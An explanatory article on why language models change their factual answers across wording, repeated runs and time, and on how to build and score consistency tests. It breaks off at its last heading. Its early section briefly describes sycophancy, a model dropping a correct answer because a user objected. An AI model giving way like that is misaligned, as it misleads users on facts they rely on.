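# When AI models change their factual answers: instability across wording, repetition and time

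## Why the same factual question can get different answers

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use these models to answer questions, and a model can give different answers to the same factual question even though the correct answer has not changed. For example, St. Louis hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics, but the International Olympic Committee had first awarded the Games to Chicago, so a good deal of text also links Chicago with 1904. A model asked which city hosted those Games might answer "St. Louis" on one occasion and "Chicago" on another.

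A model can end up giving both cities in three ways. With run-to-run variability, someone sends exactly the same request twice to the same version of a model and gets different answers (a run is one complete answer to one request). With paraphrase instability, a new wording with the same meaning, such as "Where did the 1904 Summer Games take place?", brings out the other city. Drift is a change over days or months in the answers that a named service gives to the same question, when the correct answer has not changed. It can come from a new model behind an old name or from different web search results. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* reports that on November 24, 2026, the company replaced the model behind the name "chat-latest" and announced that it would keep doing so regularly.

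A model can change its answer without being unstable. The correct answer to "Which city last hosted the Summer Olympics?" will change after the 2028 Games. "Which city hosted the 1956 Olympics?" is ambiguous, because Melbourne hosted the summer events and Cortina d'Ampezzo the winter ones, so a model that gives each answer at different times has made no mistake. "Which city did the Committee first choose for 1904?" looks like a rewording of "Which city hosted the 1904 Olympics?", but it is a different question, and its correct answer is Chicago.

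A model may also switch to Chicago because the user objected: "No, I'm fairly sure it was Chicago." Researchers call giving way like this sycophancy. The objection gives the model new text to respond to, so the request is no longer the same. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the interfaces that programs use to access its models, describes the input to a request as the whole conversation so far. A question typed into a fresh chat is therefore a different request from the same question typed after ten other messages.

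### From a question to a choice of words

Models read and write text in short chunks called tokens. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for programmers, says a token is roughly four characters of English, or three quarters of a word. Its example sentence, "ChatGPT is great!", is six tokens long. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives a figure of about 3.5 characters per token for Claude models.

To write the next token, the model takes all the text so far, question included, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The serving software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. The temperature setting enters through the softmax formula. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ the temperature, the probability of that token is

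$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Dividing the scores by $T$ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that they add up to one again. Suppose that the model has written "The host city was" and only two continuations matter: "St", which leads to St. Louis, with probability 0.6, and "Chicago" with 0.4. At temperature 0.5 the power is 2. The squares are 0.36 and 0.16, they sum to 0.52, and the new probabilities are 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69, and about 0.31. The same sum for other temperatures, along with the chance that two separate runs name different cities, looks like this:

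| Temperature | St. Louis | Chicago | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so software instead picks the most likely token every time (greedy decoding). Lowering the temperature helps less than people tend to assume. Even at 0.2, two runs in this example disagree about a fifth of the time. Temperature also never changes which candidate is most likely, so if the model had given Chicago the 0.6, temperature zero would have produced the wrong city on every run.

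How much the temperature setting matters for a real model depends on how spread out its probabilities are. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked open models each question from a four-choice general-knowledge test ten times, and counted a question as consistent if at least nine of the ten answers matched. Llama-3-8B-instruct, a small Meta model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), was consistent on 79% of questions at temperature 0.3, 62% at 0.7 and 50% at 1.0. Meta's much larger Llama-3.3-70B was consistent on 98%, 96% and 94%. The small model's average accuracy barely changed between repeats, so someone looking only at its overall score would not have noticed how many individual answers were changing. Consistent answers could still be wrong, as they were for the large model on 18% of all the questions at temperature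 0.3.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same text

If a model always picks the most likely token, identical requests should get identical answers. But on a hosted service, where a company runs the model on its own machines and many users send requests over the internet, the answers often differ because of how the machines do the arithmetic.

Computers store most of the numbers inside a language model with a fixed count of significant digits and round off the rest. Because of this rounding, the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1230 + 4 is 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the other 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, then 1238, which rounds to 1240. Language models commonly use a 16-bit format called bfloat16,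 which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits of each stored value. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a more extreme example. Its code adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders and gets 102 different results, although the true sum is zero.

The operations a model uses to produce text generally do not depend on which core of a graphics processor (GPU) finishes first. Yet a popular explanation for why the order of addition changes between two identical requests is that a GPU's many cores work at once and finish in varying order. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by running one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, and the result was the same every time, to the last bit.

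The number of requests that a server processes together varies. A GPU is most efficient when it works on many requests at once, so the server groups those that arrive at about the same time into a batch. Each request requires many long sums. When the batch is large, each core can carry out whole sums. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum into pieces, sends them to different cores and combines the partial results. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding, which can change the scores very slightly. The content of the other requests does not affect the scores, but the size of the batch can, and it depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), written by the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving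 models, gives the same account.

The effect depends on both rounding and changes in the order of the additions, because exact arithmetic would give the same result in any order, and a constant order would give the same rounding each time. Batching can change the order, but some descriptions treat batching and rounding as rival explanations. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to batching "rather than" to floating-point arithmetic, the technical name for this way of storing numbers. Hardware can also change the order. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a paper for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, found that the number of GPUs and their version also made a significant difference to the answers.

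A tiny change in the scores usually has no visible effect, because the leading token is far enough ahead to stay first. But if two tokens are nearly tied, at 0.5001 and 0.4999, a tiny change can reverse their order, and at temperature zero the model always picks the higher one. The model then predicts every later token from a different text.

Thinking Machines Lab measured how often a model's answer changes when the same prompt is repeated. It gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

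Both continuations are true, since Queens is part of New York City. The experiment counted distinct texts, so we cannot tell from it how many of the 80 versions contradicted one another on a fact. The one divergence that the post describes was harmless, and it cannot have been the main source of variety. Only eight runs continued with New York City, so at least 72 of the versions must have come from later differences among the runs that continued with Queens. A short factual answer has far fewer points where the wording can diverge than a 1,000-token biography does.

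The Lab then replaced the routines that do the sums, called kernels, with batch-invariant ones, which add in the same order however many requests share the batch. In one operation, for example, the usual kernel might split a list of 1,000 items into four pieces of 250 or into some other number of pieces, depending on how many cores need work. The new kernel always splits it into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 runs were identical, which is strong evidence that the diagnosis is right.

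The deterministic software was slower. On a separate test with a smaller model and one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, or 42 with an improved routine for one of the steps. The Lab had not tried hard to optimise the code, so faster times were possible, and Didenko and colleagues estimate that later deterministic serving reduced throughput by roughly a third. A slowdown of that size still gives a company selling millions of answers a reason not to use deterministic serving for every customer.

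### Which tokens the noise can tip

Comparing finished texts shows that a model chose a different token, but not how close the other tokens came to being chosen. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) recorded the token probabilities. They took ten questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, and ran each one 50 times alongside other questions, in batches of 2 to 16, on four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and four kinds of GPU. They compared runs only up to the point where the texts diverged, so that the probabilities were always based on the same preceding words.

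About 90% of the token probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The larger variations were all in probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, where the noise was significant and of similar size throughout the range. The noise had almost no effect on probabilities close to 0 or 1. This pattern hardly differed between the models or the GPUs. Model size also made no difference in a further test with four sizes of one model family, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger batches did produce larger variations.

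Softmax explains the pattern. Fu and colleagues found that the raw scores vary by about the same amount everywhere. But with two candidates, a small shift $\delta$ in the gap between their scores changes the leading candidate's probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$. A shift of 0.02 changes $p$ by about 0.005 when the candidates are tied, but by only about 0.0002 when $p$ is 0.99. So this noise can change the answer to a factual question when the model's probabilities are split between candidates, but almost never when one candidate has nearly all the probability, whether or not that candidate is correct.

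At temperature zero, numerical noise that shifts a probability by five points could reverse a split of 0.52 to 0.48, but not the 0.6 to 0.4 split in the Olympic example. Fu and colleagues also stress that the noise can have a substantial effect at higher temperatures, because it alters the probabilities from which the software draws. For a short answer, though, the random draw itself matters far more. If noise lowered the probability of St. Louis from 0.60 to 0.55, the chance that two runs at temperature 1 disagree would rise only from 0.48 to about 0.50. The study's figures are probably too low for hosted services, because large models run on many GPUs and the study used only one, which Fu and colleagues regard as the best case for determinism.

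Near-ties between tokens show up in their probabilities, so a single run may be enough to estimate how prone an answer is to change, without repeating the request dozens of times. OpenAI lets users request the probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, for models that support the option.

### What the providers promise

Most companies that offer models through a programming interface do not promise identical answers to repeated requests. Anthropic warns that results at temperature 0 "will not be fully deterministic", whether a user reaches Claude directly or through another company's cloud. OpenAI has long offered a seed, a number that is supposed to fix the random draws so that a repeated request gives the same result. Its reference page now lists the seed as deprecated, meaning it is being phased out, with the warning that "Determinism is not guaranteed." OpenAI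 has also deprecated the system fingerprint, a code in each response that was meant to reveal changes in the system running the model. Its guide for programmers still presents both as the way to get "(mostly) deterministic" outputs, so a reader who finds only the guide will expect too much consistency. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, calls some variation "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint both match.

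Cohere is an exception, promising on its *Temperature* page that a temperature of 0 "will always yield the same output". It makes a similar promise for its seed, but warns that updates to the model may invalidate it. Cohere may well serve its models in a way that makes this true, but the page doesn't explain how. A user who depends on the promise can check it by sending the same request a few hundred times at different hours of the day.

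Users can no longer set the temperature to zero on a growing number of models. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* warn that a request that sets the temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released on October 7, 2026. The AWS page *Claude Fable 5*, about a June 2026 model, lists 1.0 as the only permitted value. According to the programming site Real Python, this is also true of every Anthropic model released after Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI notes that support for such settings varies, particularly among its newer reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. When a model is fixed at 1.0, the small effects of rounding matter little for most questions, because every repeat of a request is subject to the full random draw.

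Reasoning models may generate hundreds or thousands of tokens before the answer, and a change in any of them can alter the reasoning that follows. The NeurIPS paper found that the effect of rounding was especially pronounced in these models, even with greedy decoding. Small differences in early tokens grew into different chains of thought and affected accuracy. Different chains of thought can still reach the same answer, so more points of divergence don't necessarily mean more changed answers.

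### Why rewording is a different problem

Rewording a question changes the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. "Which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics?" and "Where did the 1904 Summer Games take place?" are different strings of tokens, and the model computes its probabilities from the tokens. Its basic training is to predict the next word from the words before it, which doesn't require two questions with the same meaning to produce the same probabilities. If "hosted" appears more often near "St. Louis" in the training text, and some other phrase appears more often near "Chicago", the difference can affect the answer.

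PromptEval, a study cited by Didenko and colleagues, estimated how models would score on MMLU under 100 templates, meaning the standard wording placed around each question. Within a subject, the gap between the best and worst templates averaged about 10%, though the ranking of the models across all subjects stayed largely the same.

Suppose the model gives St. Louis a probability of 0.6 and Chicago 0.4 under the first wording of the Olympic question, and 0.45 and 0.55 under the second. At temperature 1, one run of each wording will produce different cities about 51% of the time. At temperature 0.5, that rises to about 54%. At temperature 0, it is 100%, because the first wording always gets St. Louis and the second always gets Chicago. Lowering the temperature removes most run-to-run variability, but in this example it increases the disagreement between wordings. Batch-invariant kernels would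 not help either, since they would only make each wording's answer reproducible.

Temperature zero can also hide the effect of wording. If the model gives St. Louis a probability of 0.95 under one phrasing and 0.55 under another, it answers St. Louis to both at temperature zero. At temperature 1, it answers "Chicago" in about one run out of twenty with the first phrasing and nine out of twenty with the second. Someone who tests only at zero will miss this difference, which people will encounter when they use the model at its default setting.

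## Designing a consistency test and choosing its measures

To separate the effect of wording from the effect of chance, a test has to put each question in several wordings and send each wording several times. The tester picks questions with one stable answer, writes paraphrases, checks that they mean the same thing, collects the answers, groups them by meaning and computes the measures. Most mistakes in this process make a model look less stable than it is, because a paraphrase that shifts the meaning or a grading error looks like a changed answer.

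Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) set out a good procedure for the paraphrases in *Same Question, Different Answers* and used it to test 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, but they sent each wording only once. In their follow-up, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), they gave four models 402 questions in seven wordings and ran each wording five times at a temperature of 0.7.

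### Choosing the questions

A suitable question has one correct answer that will not change during the test and that a grader can recognise with little interpretation. "Which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics?" is suitable, but "Why did the 1904 Games move to St. Louis?" is not, because two quite different answers could both be right.

Answer keys can contain many errors. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. They used only 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks in one benchmark because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. A wrong key doesn't affect a measure that only compares answers with one another, but it distorts any measure of correctness. For example, if the key gives Chicago as the host of the 1904 Olympics, a model that switches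 from the correct answer, St. Louis, to Chicago will appear to improve.

Difficulty matters too, because a model that gets almost every question wrong can't switch between right and wrong very often, however much its answers vary. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama-3.1 8B answered only about 1% correctly. This pairing was the only one of the follow-up study's 12 combinations of model and question set in which rewording did not change correctness clearly more often than repetition did. A small pilot will show whether the questions are in a useful range of difficulty. The tester should not use the pilot to select only the questions on which the model's answers varied, because the final figures would then describe only those questions.

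### Writing the paraphrases

Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, write the paraphrases. Each request included a cue for either a change of structure, such as reordering the clauses or switching between the active and passive voice, or a tone, such as formal, casual or polite. A program then divided the number of words that the paraphrase and the original shared by the length of the shorter text, and discarded the paraphrase as too similar if the result was 0.8 or higher.

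The original question, "Which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics?", has seven words. The paraphrase "Where did the 1904 Summer Games take place?" shares three of them, an overlap of 0.43, so it passes the filter. "Which city was the host of the 1904 Summer Olympics?" shares six, an overlap of 0.86, so the filter rejects it even though it is a valid paraphrase. People often make small edits like this, and a tester who wants to study them should raise the threshold or leave the filter out.

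Word overlap does not measure meaning. "Which city did the Committee first choose for the 1904 Games?" has an overlap of 0.57 and passes easily, but its correct answer is Chicago.

### Checking that the paraphrases mean the same

GPT-4.1-mini, again acting as the judge, compared each paraphrase with the original question. It was told to reply yes or no on whether the two questions were interchangeable, made the same assumptions and allowed the same answer. An entailment model, a smaller program that estimates whether one text follows from another, then scored each pair in both directions. A paraphrase was kept only if both scores were above 0.75.

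The check has to run in both directions because a paraphrase can lose a condition. For example, "Where did the 1956 Games take place?" drops the word "Summer" from "Which city hosted the 1956 Summer Olympics?" A question about the 1956 Summer Games is also about the 1956 Games, so the pair might pass when checked from the original to the paraphrase. It should fail in the reverse direction, because the paraphrase could also be about the winter events in Cortina d'Ampezzo.

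Five people then judged whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs had exactly the same meaning. They agreed with the automatic checks on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and on 96.9% from SimpleQA. Agreement was lower in mathematics, at 94.6% for the harder set of problems and 92.4% for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

Even a low rate of bad paraphrases can affect many questions, because each question usually has several paraphrases. Suppose that 3% of the paraphrases that pass screening have changed the meaning, and that these errors fall at random. With eight paraphrases per question, the chance that at least one is bad is $1 - 0.97^8$, or about 22%. At an error rate of 8%, it is about 49%. A single bad paraphrase has a limited effect on an average over all the wordings, but it can make the whole question fail under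 a measure that requires every wording to succeed.

A model that both writes and judges the paraphrases may overlook the same shifts in meaning in both roles. To check for this, Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase. Agreement with people on GSM8K rose to about 97.7%, and the average number of paraphrases per question fell from 8.4 to 7.3. They conclude that their findings do not depend on how strict the filter is. That is fair for the weaker models, but the filter mattered for the strongest ones. The mismatch rate, a measure of instability defined below, fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1. Having fewer paraphrases may explain some of the drop, but removing bad ones probably explains a good part of it, so more stable models need to be tested with better paraphrases.

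How well automatic filters work also depends on the kind of rewording. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had people assess 4,452 paraphrases and compared their judgments with the results of automatic rules. Of the paraphrases that passed the rules, people accepted 92.6% when the task was to make a text more formal, 66.6% when it was to replace words with synonyms, and 42.6% when it was to switch between active and passive voice. They also rejected paraphrases that sounded unnatural or ignored the instructions, so not every rejected paraphrase had changed the meaning. Even so, switching voice is one of the cues in the Faghih pipeline, and paraphrases of that type deserve a closer look.

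Chataigner and colleagues keep the original text when no paraphrase passes. That is a sensible way to complete a dataset, but in a consistency test it would give the model the same wording twice under two labels, making the model look more stable than it is. It is better to drop the question or set a minimum number of valid wordings, as the follow-up study did by keeping only questions with at least five. The drawback is that questions that are hard to paraphrase disappear from the results.

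They mainly argue that paraphrases should resemble what the intended users write. A model asked for a polite or formal version tends to produce a complete, grammatical sentence, but a person in a hurry may type "1904 olympics host city". Real users' questions are the best guide to which wordings to test, if the tester has access to them and permission to use them.

People should check the paraphrases before anyone sees the model's answers. A tester who rechecks only the wordings on which the model failed will remove some bad paraphrases but keep equally bad ones on which the model happened to succeed.

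### Collecting the runs

Each run should start a new conversation, because earlier messages are part of the request. The instructions, tools and settings should stay fixed and match those that users will have. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but note that this may overstate the reliability of agents that work best at a higher temperature.

Repeats are needed even at temperature zero. The follow-up study sent 6,596 wordings of GSM8K problems a second time with identical settings and greedy decoding. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 2.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. A study that sends each wording only once would count these changes as effects of wording.

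The tester should shuffle the requests. If all runs of one wording go out on Monday and all runs of another on Tuesday, the effect of a model update on Monday night will look like an effect of wording. Stored replies can make a model look more consistent than it is, because software between the tester and the model may save an answer and return it for repeated requests, so that five runs yield only one independent answer. Length limits can also distort the results. One part of the follow-up limited answers to the mathematics problems to 256 tokens, and Faghih and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the disagreement between repeats, presumably because a cut-off answer can lack its final result.

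### Grading the answers and grouping them by meaning

"St. Louis", "Saint Louis" and "It was St. Louis, Missouri" are the same answer, so comparing answers letter by letter would exaggerate the instability. The tester needs to group the answers that give the same fact, then decide which group is correct. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely answers spread over different meanings, is calculated from the same kind of groups.

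Refusals and answers that differ in precision need grouping rules set in advance. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are compatible, but the first is more precise. If a looser answer counts as the same as a precise one, contradictory answers can end up in the same group. For example, "1904" matches both "July 1904" and "September 1904". A simple solution is to fix the precision in the question ("In which year ...?") and ignore any extra detail. Refusals should have their own group, because "I don't know" does not state a different fact.

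For the factual questions, Faghih and colleagues used four judge models, which labelled each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. A label counted only if at least three judges agreed, including both OpenAI models. This is much better than relying on one judge, but all four judges were also among the models under test, so a model that answers a question wrongly may make the same error when grading it. The rule also excludes answers on which the judges disagree, and these may well be the unclear ones. The results cover 419 of the 511 TruthfulQA questions for GPT-3.5 but only 226 for Qwen-3 1.7B in its reasoning mode, and judge disagreement probably explains much of the loss.

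Even a good judge can make stable answers look unstable. Suppose a model gives the same correct answer to nine wordings of a question, and the judge mislabels 2% of answers at random. The chance of at least one wrong label is $1 - 0.98^9$, or about 17%, so roughly one stable question in six would look unstable. Grading each distinct answer to a question once and reusing the verdict removes this problem for answers with identical text.

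The choice of judge can be the largest source of uncertainty in a test's results. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judge models decide whether 141 responses were safe, then traced the uncertainty in the average score to its sources. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of it, and their disagreements over particular responses for another 16.7%. These shares are probably higher than they would be in a factual test, because judging safety takes more interpretation than checking the name of a city.

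Multiple-choice questions don't need a judge. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) uses only multiple-choice questions for this reason. But the order of the options may also affect a model's answer, and researchers disagree about how much of the instability in these tests comes from the scoring method.

### Measuring whether answers agree

The agreement rate is the probability that two answers drawn at random from a set give the same fact. If a question has $n$ answers, of which $n_c$ belong to group $c$, then

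$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose five runs give St. Louis three times, Chicago once and Paris once. There are 20 ordered pairs of runs, and 3 × 2 = 6 of them match, so the agreement rate is 0.30. Many studies instead add up the squared share of each answer, which here gives 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44. That figure is higher because it also counts each run as matching itself. The gap shrinks as the number of runs grows. Ganesh and colleagues call this measure self-consistency, a name that other papers use for majority voting.

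A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an agreement rate of 1, so the rate doesn't measure accuracy. To find out where disagreement comes from, the tester has to compute the rate once for runs of the same wording and again for runs of different wordings.

Ambiguity, as Ganesh and colleagues define it, is the share of questions on which at least two wordings get different answers. With $N$ questions,

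$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{\text{questions with at least two different answers}}{N}$$

Ambiguity, the share of questions that receive more than one answer, is easy to explain, but it counts a question on which one wording in twenty differs the same as one that splits ten to ten. It also grows with the size of the test. If each new wording has a 10% chance of producing a second answer, five wordings will reveal one for 41% of questions and twenty for 88%. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) found that the number of distinct answers was still rising when they added a fifth paraphrase. Two ambiguity figures are comparable only if both tests used the same number of wordings and runs.

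Ganesh and colleagues also set a threshold so that a single odd answer doesn't count as instability. They call a question prompt-sensitive if its agreement rate is below 0.8. With two different answers, this happens when the less common one makes up more than about 11% of responses.

Both measures lose information if the tester applies them to labels of right and wrong instead of to the answers. Chicago, Paris and London are three different answers to the Olympic question, but they all get the label "incorrect" and so appear to agree perfectly. For the mathematics problems, Faghih and colleagues computed their figures once with all wrong answers grouped together and once with each wrong number as a separate answer. Reporting both is good practice, because a model that repeats one mistake needs a different remedy from a model that makes a new guess each time.

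### Measuring whether correctness holds up

The mismatch rate is the share of questions for which the label of the original wording differs from the majority label across the wordings:

$$\text{mismatch rate} = \frac{\text{questions where original label} \neq \text{majority label}}{N}$$

The flip rate looks only at questions that the model got right in the original wording:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{original right and majority wrong}}{\text{original right}}$$

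Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. When the questions are paraphrased, the majority answer across wordings is wrong for 10 of these and right for 10 of the 30 it had missed. Accuracy is still 70%, but the mismatch rate is 20% and the flip rate is 10/70, or 14%. Neither measure counts disagreements that leave the majority answer unchanged, so a question the model gets wrong on three of eight wordings can still be classed as stable. The tester also has to decide in advance how to handle ties and whether to include the answer to the original wording in the majority count.

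The flip rate can rest on very few questions. Qwen-3 1.7B has a flip rate of 72.7% on SimpleQA, but it answered only about 11 of 1,026 questions correctly in the original wording, so the figure represents 8 flips. Luck also inflates the flip rate. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly in any wording. When it gets the original right, there is still about a 50% chance that most of its answers to the other wordings will be wrong, even though wording has no effect. The reverse rate, from wrong to right, helps put the flip rate in context.

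Two further measures mark the limits of what a model does across wordings. Accuracy on any wording is the share of questions that it gets right at least once, and accuracy on all wordings is the share that it never gets wrong. If $y_{ij}$ is 1 when the answer to wording $j$ of question $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise, then

$$A_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j y_{ij} \qquad A_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_j y_{ij}$$

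Faghih and colleagues interpret accuracy on any wording as a sign of knowledge that the model has but can't always retrieve, because a lucky guess is unlikely when there are thousands of possible answers. That argument fails when there are only a few possible answers. On a test with four options, a program that picks at random has a $1 - 0.75^8$, or 90%, chance of being right at least once in eight wordings. Accuracy on all wordings can understate what a model knows, because one bad paraphrase or grading error is enough to fail a question. Adding wordings can only raise accuracy on any wording and lower accuracy on all wordings, so reports of either measure need to include the number of wordings.

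The corresponding measures for repeated runs of a single wording are pass@k, the share of questions answered correctly at least once in $k$ runs, and pass^k, the share answered correctly in all $k$. If a question had $c$ correct answers in $n$ runs, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, unbiased estimates of its contribution are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

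The brackets count the ways of choosing $k$ runs. With four correct answers out of five, there are 10 ways to choose two runs, and both are correct in 6 of them, so pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.8 would give 0.64, but this method gives slightly too high an estimate on average. Pass@k is appropriate when someone can easily recognise a right answer, for example by running a piece of code. A person who asks a factual question because they don't know the answer can't tell which of the five runs are correct, so pass^k is closer to what they need.

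### The outcome consistency of Rabanser and colleagues

Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures for agents, using five runs and five paraphrases of each task. Four concern consistency: whether the outcome repeats, whether the agent takes the same kinds of action, whether it takes them in the same order, and whether the cost stays similar. Three concern robustness to failing tools, altered tool formats and reworded instructions. The other five cover how well the agent's stated confidence matches its success, and how often and how badly it breaks rules. For factual questions the main one is outcome consistency. If $p$ is the share of runs that succeed on a task, it is

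$$C = (2p-1)^2$$

averaged over all tasks. It is 1 when every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 when half succeed. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The formula equals $1 - 4p(1-p)$, and $2p(1-p)$ is the probability that two independent runs get different labels, so outcome consistency is the agreement on right and wrong, stretched so that a coin toss scores 0 instead of 0.5.

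A February 2026 version of the paper used a different formula, which divided the sample variance of the outcomes by $p(1-p)$. With five runs, the sample variance is always 1.25 times $p(1-p)$, so a task with four successes got the same score as one with three. The final version credits four readers with spotting a mistake in the calculation. The new formula has a smaller problem. With five runs, a task with a true success rate of one half scores 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs cannot split evenly between success and failure. Multiplying $p(1-p)$ by 1.25 corrects this.

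Outcome consistency does not distinguish one wrong answer from another. Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City chatbot that gave different incorrect answers to ten journalists who asked the same question. With no successes, $p$ is 0 and the chatbot's outcome consistency is a perfect 1. A factual test should therefore also report the agreement rate on the answers.

Their measure of robustness to rewording is the accuracy on paraphrases divided by the accuracy on the original, with a maximum of 1. In the 100-question example above, where 20 answers switched between correct and incorrect but accuracy stayed at 70%, it would be 1. The measure detects an overall loss of accuracy, but not individual changes that cancel each other out.

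### Splitting the variation between wording and chance

Suppose that a tester asks one question in four wordings, with five runs of each, and gets 5, 5, 4 and 1 correct answers. In total 15 of 20 are correct, so the accuracy is 75%. A quantity that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has a variance of $p(1-p)$, which here is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. This total splits exactly into two parts. If $p_w$ is the share correct for wording $w$, $\bar p$ the overall share and $W$ the number of wordings,

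$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{W}\sum_w (p_w-\bar p)^2 + \frac{1}{W}\sum_w p_w(1-p_w)$$

The left-hand sum measures how far the wordings differ from one another, and the right-hand sum how much the runs vary within each wording.

| Wording | Correct runs | Share correct | Squared distance from 0.75 | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| B | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 0.0625 | 0 |
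| C | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.0025 | 0.16 |
| D | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.3025 | 0.16 |
| Average | 15 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.1075 | 0.08 |

The variance between wordings is 0.1075, or 57% of the total, and the variance between runs is 0.08. About 70% of the variance between wordings comes from wording D, so someone should reread it to check that it has the same meaning as the others.

Both parts need a correction, because five runs give only a rough estimate of each wording's true success rate. The variance between runs comes out too small on average, by a factor of 4/5, so the corrected value is 0.08 × 5/4 = 0.10. The variance between wordings is partly due to chance, since even identical wordings would rarely get identical scores. If the four wordings are a sample of the many that people might use, the tester divides the sum of the squared distances, 0.43, by 3 instead of 4 to get 0.143, then subtracts the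 part due to chance, 0.10 / 5 runs = 0.02. That leaves about 0.123 for wording and 0.10 for chance, or 55% and 45%.

The correction barely changes the split here, but it becomes essential with fewer runs. If four wordings all have the same true success rate, wording has no effect. The uncorrected formula will still, on average, attribute about 16% of the variance to wording with five runs each, about 43% with two, and all of it with one.

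A test without repeats cannot be corrected in this way. A single run of a wording is either right or wrong, so its share correct is 1 or 0 and the calculated variance between runs is always zero. In the worked example, running each wording once has a 68% chance of producing three right answers and one wrong one. The tester would then calculate the same total variance of 0.1875, assign all of it to wording, and be unable to detect the mistake from the data. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of the variance in creative writing outputs to repeated sampling from the same model, and warns that testers who take only one sample can mistake this variance for an effect of the prompt.

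The split also has a plainer form. From the same 20 answers, the tester can estimate what would happen to someone who asks twice, either repeating one wording or using two different ones:

| Two answers from | Both right | At least one right | One right, one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same wording | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Different wordings | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.45 |

Halving the values in the last column gives the corrected variances, which are 0.10 for runs alone and 0.223 for runs and wording together. Changing the wording makes at least one success more likely but two successes less likely. Pass^k measured with a single wording can therefore overstate how dependable a model is for people who phrase their questions differently.

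If wording made no difference, the five wrong answers would be scattered at random over the 20 runs. Four or more would land on the same wording in 304 of the 15,504 possible arrangements, or about 2%. For one question chosen in advance, that is fairly strong evidence that wording matters. But in a test of 500 such questions, about ten would show a pattern this uneven by chance.

### How many runs and wordings are enough

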